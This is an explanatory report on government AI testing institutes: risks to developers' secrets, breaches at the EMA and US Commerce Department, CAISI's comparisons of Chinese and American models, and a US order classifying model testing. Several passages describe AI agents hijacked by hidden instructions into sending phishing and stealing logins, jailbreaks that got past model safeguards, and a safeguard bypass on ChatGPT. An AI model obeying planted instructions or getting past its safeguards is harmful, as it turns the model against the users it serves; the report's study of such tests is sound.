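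Security clearance is least effective at protecting know-how that people carry in their heads. Davies's team broke through ChatGPT's newest safeguards in about six hours. A member of that team who later joined Google would know roughly which approaches had worked against OpenAI, whatever the exit paperwork forbade. Even an entirely honest person with the highest clearance in Britain might use those approaches without thinking of them as OpenAI's or AISI's information.

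Some of that movement is good for safety. If a former AISI tester helps Google fix a weakness that OpenAI's models share, the public is better off, and OpenAI loses little as long as it fixed its own models first. The harm is greater when the tester remembers how a rival's product works, such as how its classifiers decide what to block.

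## Breaches at agencies that hold companies' secrets

Vetting does not protect against an outsider who breaks into an agency's computers. Nobody appears to have reported such a break-in at AISI or CAISI, so the best evidence on how well governments guard companies' secrets comes from other agencies. In 2020 hackers stole vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. In 2023 hackers stole email from the US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

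### The vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually sends the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a dossier covering its manufacturing process, quality controls, and the results of its laboratory and clinical trials. In late 2020 EMA was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines, and many governments would have liked to read those dossiers.

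EMA disclosed the attack on 9 December 2020. BioNTech, which developed its vaccine with Pfizer, said the intruders had accessed documents from the vaccine's application but had not breached either company's systems, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020). The next day EMA's head, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee that the attack had gone on for a couple of weeks, according to SecurityWeek, a trade news site. Moderna later acknowledged that the intruders had also seen documents from its application (Mezher, *Cyberattack*, 2021).

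EMA later found that the intruders had accessed only one IT application and had mainly looked for data on Covid-19 medicines and vaccines. In January 2021 some of the files appeared online, including confidential emails from the previous November about the evaluation of the vaccines. EMA said the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. In its next update, it said that individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had combined material from different users, made screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. The thieves therefore seem to have manipulated the emails mostly by selecting and relabelling them.

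Accounts differ on how the attackers got into EMA's systems. Reuters (2021) reported that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, citing sources close to the investigation, blamed Chinese spies and a Russian intelligence agency. The Chinese reportedly entered through a German university in the first half of 2020. The Russians came later, exploited flaws in EMA's two-step verification and stayed for more than a month, according to Gizmodo. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an unfinished entry by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes emails disguised as messages from colleagues that installed malware on the computers of selected EMA staff. These could be different steps in the same operation. EMA named no culprit when it disclosed the breach, so the public case against China and Russia depends on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

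The theft did less harm than might be expected. The EU authorised two Covid-19 vaccines around the turn of the year, and EMA said its timelines hadn't changed. There is no public evidence that anyone used the files to copy a vaccine. According to Engadget, the Russian intruders wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and in what quantities. That information would help a government sell its own vaccine but wouldn't help anyone make one.

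The leak did more visible damage to EMA's reputation. The agency had to publicly deny rushing its review (Research Professional News, *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*). That damage may have been limited, though. In the Netherlands, talk of political pressure on EMA spread mostly among people who already distrusted the vaccines, and willingness to be vaccinated was rising.

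### The emails at the Commerce Department

The second theft is much better documented, thanks to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation.

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. A group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens without stealing a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the group use it to open company and government mailboxes too. The Board concluded that the group could have entered essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online.

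The attack was selective, with Microsoft identifying 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft and other investigators linked the group to the Chinese state, and Google connected it to a 2009 campaign that stole trade secrets from Google and many other companies. The US government also obtained a copy of a server the attackers had used, which is firmer evidence than any published about the EMA breach.

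Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June 2023 that the department was a victim, and at first dated the theft to 21 June. Later logs showed that the intruders had first entered on 6 June, 17 days before the department knew. Commerce had not bought the premium licence that recorded access to individual emails, and Microsoft had not collected those records. The department asked for Microsoft's own logs to check whether its bureaus, which include NIST, were affected, but it received only some of them and couldn't complete its assessment. The US testing institute did not yet exist, so no AI company's test results were at risk.

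The Board found the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. It did not detect the theft on its own. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the group got the key. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the key had been stolen.

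This case counts against the view that secrets are safe with companies and unsafe with governments, because a company's errors let the thieves in and the State Department detected the intrusion. Microsoft is also one of the five developers whose models CAISI now tests. If the centre's email still runs on Microsoft's service, rival developers have to trust Microsoft's security as well as the government's.

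### What a thief would find at a testing institute

A drug dossier describes how the applicant makes the product as well as how it performed in tests. The manufacturing details could stay useful to a competitor who stole them for as long as the applicant keeps making the product. A testing institute that never receives a model's weights or training method has no equivalent document.

The institute still has things worth stealing:

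| Record | Who would want it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys to an unreleased or reduced-safeguard model | Criminals and spies who want to use the model | Until the test ends or the developer cancels the keys |
| Reports of working attacks on safeguards | People who want to misuse the model | Until the developer fixes the flaw, or longer if other models share it |
| Documents describing the safeguards | The same people | Until the developer redesigns them |
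| Scores for an unreleased model | Rival developers, foreign governments | Mostly until release, longer for a reduced-safeguard version |
| Transcripts of dangerous tasks | Hackers, would-be weapon makers, developers who want training data | Until defenders patch the software for a cyberattack, possibly years for biology |
| The institute's private questions and scaffolds | Developers who want better scores, states curious about what officials fear | Until the institute replaces them |

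The access keys are the most valuable item on the day of the theft. A key to a model with reduced safeguards would let a thief ask for help that the public version refuses. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen key to enter a cloud account behind the EU's main website and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, according to *Хакеры атаковали системы Еврокомиссии и могли получить доступ к персональным данным сотрудников* (2026). The theft may have affected at least 29 other EU bodies.

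Keys expire, but an intruder already inside the institute's network when a key arrives can use it for the whole test. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, far longer than AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could accept the key only from the institute's own network, but that wouldn't stop someone working from inside it. Unlike a drug company, the developer has a record of every use of a stolen key in its own logs.

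A thief who reached only the institute's email, as Storm-0558 did at Commerce, would probably miss most of the transcripts. The emails might be more convenient, though, because they would show which models were under test, when the developers planned to release them and which results had alarmed the staff, without the thief having to read thousands of pages of logs. Most of this would soon be out of date, as Anthropic's published lead on The Last Ones was. But the Board thought Storm-0558 had given priority to valuable, time-sensitive material, and an unreleased model's scores fit that description.

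A transcript that shows a working attack on a piece of software loses most of its value when the owners install a patch, but one in which an unprotected model explains a difficult step in growing a pathogen stays valuable because biology has no equivalent fix. An institute could reasonably delete the pathogen transcripts first, or never store them on its general network, even though researchers would lose the chance to check old results.

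The EMA leak suggests that stolen email could also be used for disinformation. Testers disagree in private about how dangerous a model is, as drug reviewers disagree about a vaccine. A hostile state could select a few of those messages, add misleading titles and publish them as proof that officials had hidden a danger to please a company. Because the emails could all be genuine, the institute would have trouble denying the story quickly, and a full answer might require publishing more of the developer's confidential results. The emails would stay useful for this after the model was obsolete.

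### Intrusions that go unnoticed or unannounced

Two well-known cases are a poor guide to how often these thefts happen, because a theft becomes known only if the agency notices the intruder and someone tells the public.

The Storm-0558 case suggests how hard such intrusions are to notice. State was the first of the 22 organisations to discover the intrusion, and Microsoft then identified the other 21. State had paid for the premium logs and had spent three years learning to recognise odd mailbox activity. Its analysts had written their own alert, and they investigated when it went off even though it had produced false alarms before. The Board heard that few organisations analysed those logs in detail. It also heard that the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May, because Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days.

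Agencies that notice a breach may not disclose it. If De Volkskrant's sources were right, Chinese spies entered EMA's systems months before the attack that the agency disclosed, and the public learned of it only from a newspaper. EMA might also have said less about the later theft if the thieves hadn't put the files online, which a spy who wants information rather than publicity has no reason to do.

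The closest reported case to an intrusion at an AI testing body was an attack in autumn 2026 on the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office. The Commission detected attackers in its network on 22 October and confirmed the attack four days later, but said nothing publicly until Politico broke the story on 19 November, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The attackers used ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. The main civil servants' union complained that staff had learned of the breach from the press, according to Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026).

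The Commission first said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, then confirmed that the attackers had taken names and email addresses from EU Academy, its online training platform. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a group with Chinese state backing, but nobody has officially attributed the attack. The intruders don't seem to have sought particular people or systems and may have been testing how far they could get, according to *Συναγερμός στην ΕΕ* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

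None of this coverage mentions the AI Office's files, and the office may keep them on systems the attackers never reached. The files would be worth stealing, because the AI Act lets the office ask developers for technical documentation on a model's architecture, size, training methods and data. Such documentation is far closer to a drug dossier than anything AISI or CAISI is known to receive, and it would stay valuable for longer than a test score.

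Serious incidents seem fairly common at EU institutions. In July 2026 the EU's cyber defence officials told national governments that the institutions had suffered eight "significant incidents" since January, according to Mediafax's *Alertă de securitate la Bruxelles*, which relays a briefing obtained by Politico. The officials also complained that the institutions had no common system for exchanging sensitive documents. It isn't clear how many of the eight incidents were already public, or whether any involved a company's secrets.

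The lack of reported intrusions at AISI and CAISI is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that someone has broken into a testing institute, and believes the public hears about one in four such break-ins. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 16%. If the public heard about nine in ten, the estimate would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but the delays at the Commission and the missing logs at Commerce make one in four more plausible than nine in ten.

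The true number may be low. The institutes are young and small, and AISI can call on colleagues from GCHQ, whose job includes defending government networks. A spy might also gain more by attacking developers directly, since they hold the weights and training methods.

How soon a developer would hear of a breach is more urgent. EMA contacted the companies whose documents the intruders had read. The Commission posted a general notice on the EU Academy website rather than writing individually to the users whose details it had lost, according to IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026). NIST's public descriptions of its agreements include no promise to notify a developer of a breach. A month's delay would matter little if the intruders took last year's scores, but a developer can't cancel a stolen key until it knows about the theft.

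## US government reports comparing Chinese and American models

CAISI's reports on Chinese AI models put few company secrets at risk. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so anyone, including CAISI, can usually download a model and run it on their own servers without the company's help. The remaining question is how the government uses the results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of American AI chips, and the commerce secretary has used CAISI's results to argue against relying on foreign AI.

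CAISI published five comparisons between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with AISI.

| Date | Chinese models | American models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
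| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Well behind on hacking tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

A sixth report, in September 2026, covered the hacking skills of GLM-5.3.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

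CAISI ran the first comparison on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest model. One American model also did similar work for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.

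The largest gaps were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most resistant model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

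CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI's main comparison set DeepSeek against the best American model, which was a closed one in most tests. A table CAISI published in December with its Kimi K2 Thinking results also allows a comparison between open-weight models. gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the table, scored below DeepSeek V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks and above it on the two cyber benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, gpt-oss scored 43% and DeepSeek scored 55%. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers had a reason to pick DeepSeek, though the hijacking results were a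 reason to hesitate.

The December report also found that political bias depended on language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

By May 2026 CAISI was summarising the gap as a length of time. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

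p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all its results at once, then puts the capabilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, so it should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 solves half. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

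The average hides a very uneven set of results. V4 came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It trailed by more than 30 points on the other three:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
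| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would put the lag well below eight months, and giving most of it to hacking might put the lag higher.

The same report reversed the 2025 finding on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That rule could exclude a model that charges more per token but needs fewer tokens to finish a task. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out the cost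 of failed attempts.

### The reports of summer 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to a Chinese developer. CAISI found that the model's cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but the model was more vulnerable than American closed models to custom attacks developed by CAISI's software. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

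GLM-5.2 had no secrets at stake, but the report also published scores for its American rivals. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview scored 66% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI ran these models without their system-level safeguards. Comparing an open-weight model with closed ones can therefore depend on special access to the closed models, and competitors can read the published scores.

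Unusually, the testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the model's weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI say that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome of an exploit, while the best American models did so on about half. But K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so it could attack a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it access.

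Z.ai said in August that it would delay GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

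### Disputes over the method

The private benchmarks are the hardest part for outsiders to check. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind, largely because of tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Anyone can download V4 or pay to run GPT-5.5, but nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on the questions. Training on public tests could explain why V4 scored well on them and poorly on private ones, but the gap could also arise if PortBench happens to suit American models.

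CAISI took some steps to answer this. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI says it committed to its V4 benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by result, though outsiders have to take this on trust.

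The set of tests also changes between reports. The July report on GLM-5.2 dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had trailed badly, and added ExploitBench. That change could explain some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six. Scores on the same test can differ between reports too. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in its own report and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later.

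CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without system-level safeguards to measure their highest ability, and with them to measure how well the version the public gets resists misuse. Each choice makes sense, but no customer can buy a product with both sets of scores. CAISI ran the Chinese models without extra filters throughout, as they would run for someone hosting them, and acknowledges that results through the developers' own services might differ.

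CAISI's choice of American models has also drawn criticism. MeriTalk (2025) pointed out that the DeepSeek study left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have worsened the American average on misleading answers. CAISI may have chosen the models for convenience, since in 2025 it had agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic, which made all four American models in the study.

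CAISI's chart for V4 showed the gap widening, but an index by Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, showed it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which also suspected CAISI of a political agenda. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested models on finding flaws in web applications it had built for the purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test covered one kind of hacking and included no Anthropic model, so it doesn't refute CAISI, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the task.

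### Who has used the findings

When CAISI released the DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The study found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack, but it couldn't show that foreign models in general are dangerous because it tested only one developer's. Nine months later, a different Chinese model withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. Lutnick also cited the Kimi K3 report as evidence that the United States still led.

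The best-known bans came before CAISI published its study at the end of September 2025, so they could not have been based on it. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, members of Congress proposed a federal ban in February, and Commerce's own bureaus had reportedly barred it by March. The study later gave supporters of such measures an official source to cite. One reaction in Axios was that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited it in a policy brief that November (FDD 2025).

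Congress provides a clearer case of a finding feeding into policy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It cites CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3, and its recommendations include building an American alternative and tracking which models companies run. The committees also drew on classified briefings, company documents and Anthropic's tests, and concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI's finding ranks GLM-5.3 only among open-weight models, so that conclusion rests more on Anthropic's report of skills comparable to those of Mythos Preview.

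The talk of sanctions coincided with CAISI's testing, but there is no visible link between them. After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology, were "on the table," according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*. Bessent accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation, which CAISI's scores don't measure. The Week's *AI* reports that the White House was also considering limits on Chinese models, and that 200 smaller tech companies had written to oppose the limits.

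### What the gap means for chip controls

People on several sides of the debate over chip export controls can cite the same gap between Chinese and American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow there, contrasted Moonshot's claim to rival the best American models with the joint British and American assessment. A supporter of controls can read the gap as a sign that they work. But analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* thought K3 showed the controls' limits, which can be an argument for tightening or abandoning them.

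Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who wanted stricter controls so that the United States would be further ahead, but who couldn't say how far ahead would be enough. Without a target, measuring the lead more precisely wouldn't settle the policy question, because an eight-month lead and a four-month lead would both support stricter controls.

### The same department as export control

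NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and maintains the Entity List, are both part of the Commerce Department under Lutnick. A CAISI result can therefore reach export officials without leaving the department. Export powers can also apply to American models, as a June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models showed.

None of this is evidence that the bureau orders CAISI's tests or acts on them. Commerce put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, well before CAISI tested any of its models. The stated reason was that the company helped modernise China's military, which benchmark scores reveal little about. No listing is publicly known to have relied on a CAISI score, though internal advice would leave no public trace.

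The more plausible risk is pressure on what CAISI publishes. The department's secretary has announced that "American AI dominates", and CAISI might hesitate to report otherwise. So far it has reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent and that a Z.ai model was hard to hijack, which suggests it doesn't publish only results that suit the department. Outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld others.

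### How the reports look from China

Lutnick described DeepSeek's models as "adversary AI," though the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase to the DeepSeek study itself. CAISI's later reports used more neutral language. Still, a Chinese developer with a closed model would have little reason to give it to a centre that also measures China's progress for a rival government.

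No Chinese ministry appears to have responded to CAISI's findings in detail. Most of the available Chinese reaction is commentary on the wider American debate. In September 2026 the Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng translated a CNAS report recommending that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The journal's introduction, on the news site Huxiu, described the stated security threats as a way of lobbying for measures to suppress China.

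Chinese companies may also be disclosing less. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said future findings would go to state vulnerability databases. Colville attributes the change to Beijing's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities, not to American testing.

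China doesn't seem to publish an equivalent series on American models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory included some in a 2025 risk study, but as research rather than a government assessment of a rival country. A Chinese institute would also find it difficult to copy CAISI's method. It could download gpt-oss, but the strongest American models, such as GPT-5.5, are closed, and their developers don't offer them in China. Any Chinese government tests of closed American models would probably need indirect access, which officials would have little reason to publicize.

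CAISI's own access could also shrink. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would need Chinese developers' cooperation to test those models, and they might be reluctant to give it after seeing how CAISI has used its results.

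## The US order that moved model testing behind classification

CAISI could publish its comparisons of Chinese and American models because it is a civilian agency. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made part of the testing of American models classified and gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the spy agency that intercepts foreign communications and defends the US government's secret networks. By the following week, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

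Rivals can learn less about a developer's model when the test results stay secret. But the order gives those results to agencies whose work includes espionage and hacking, and outsiders can't check whether the tests are sound or fair.

### What the order sets up

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers had reason to care about the difference. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 16% during a 30-day review and about 55% during a 90-day review.

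The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Pentagon representatives. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a say in designing the system but isn't among the officials consulted on that decision.

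The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen their defences, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". This goes further than anything NIST has published about CAISI's agreements. A limit on *use* could stop an agency from exploiting a company's results for its own purposes, which ordinary secrecy laws barely restrict. But the order doesn't define "appropriate", and under its final section it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against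 the government. A developer that thought an agency had misused its results would have to rely on whatever terms it had signed.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses that the administration doesn't pick winners and losers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form". Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Within ten days of the signing, Commerce had used its export powers against two Anthropic models, so developers knew what the government could do without their cooperation.

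### The halt to CAISI's publications

Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order. The White House had already told CAISI to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until the order was complete, which would explain why it disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

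Some officials saw a struggle for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to have a bigger role in evaluation, while others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

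OpenAI sided with CAISI and wanted it strengthened. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could already do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever ran it.

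The halt was partial, since CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why, but that description fits its work on American models better. The July report on GLM-5.2 included scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If officials had stopped the reports mainly to protect American companies' results, they would probably have removed those scores too. The reported struggle over who runs testing is a more likely explanation for the halt.

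### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August it briefed a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials also told them to expect a public event promoting the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

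Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. That description seems broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

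During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Such controls would make a stolen key harder to misuse. Nolan read the limit on employees as covering the developer's own staff, which would stop a company from using its unreleased model for everyday work while the government examined it.

The published accounts don't make clear whether the secure environment belongs to the developer or the government. If it belongs to the government, the developer would have to hand over the weights. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own safety tests. Answers about architecture and training data would include the kind of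 trade secret that AISI says it never receives.

Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the process wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Some makers of open-weight models feared that customers would favour closed models that looked "government-approved", although Nolan noted that being excluded also spares these makers a regulatory hurdle.

### The lawsuit over the framework

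On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had set up under the same order. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered within the ten days agencies have to decide whether to speed up a request. It attributed the delay to limited resources and gave no timeline more specific than "more than 20 days".

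Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on its website. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal basis, arguing that the order classified only the benchmark. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It quoted an unnamed White House official who had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

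Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose their value. New models were already going through the review, California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and the law protecting companies that share data with GOLD EAGLE was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it.

The White House's science office responded quickly, releasing 132 pages by 15 September with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

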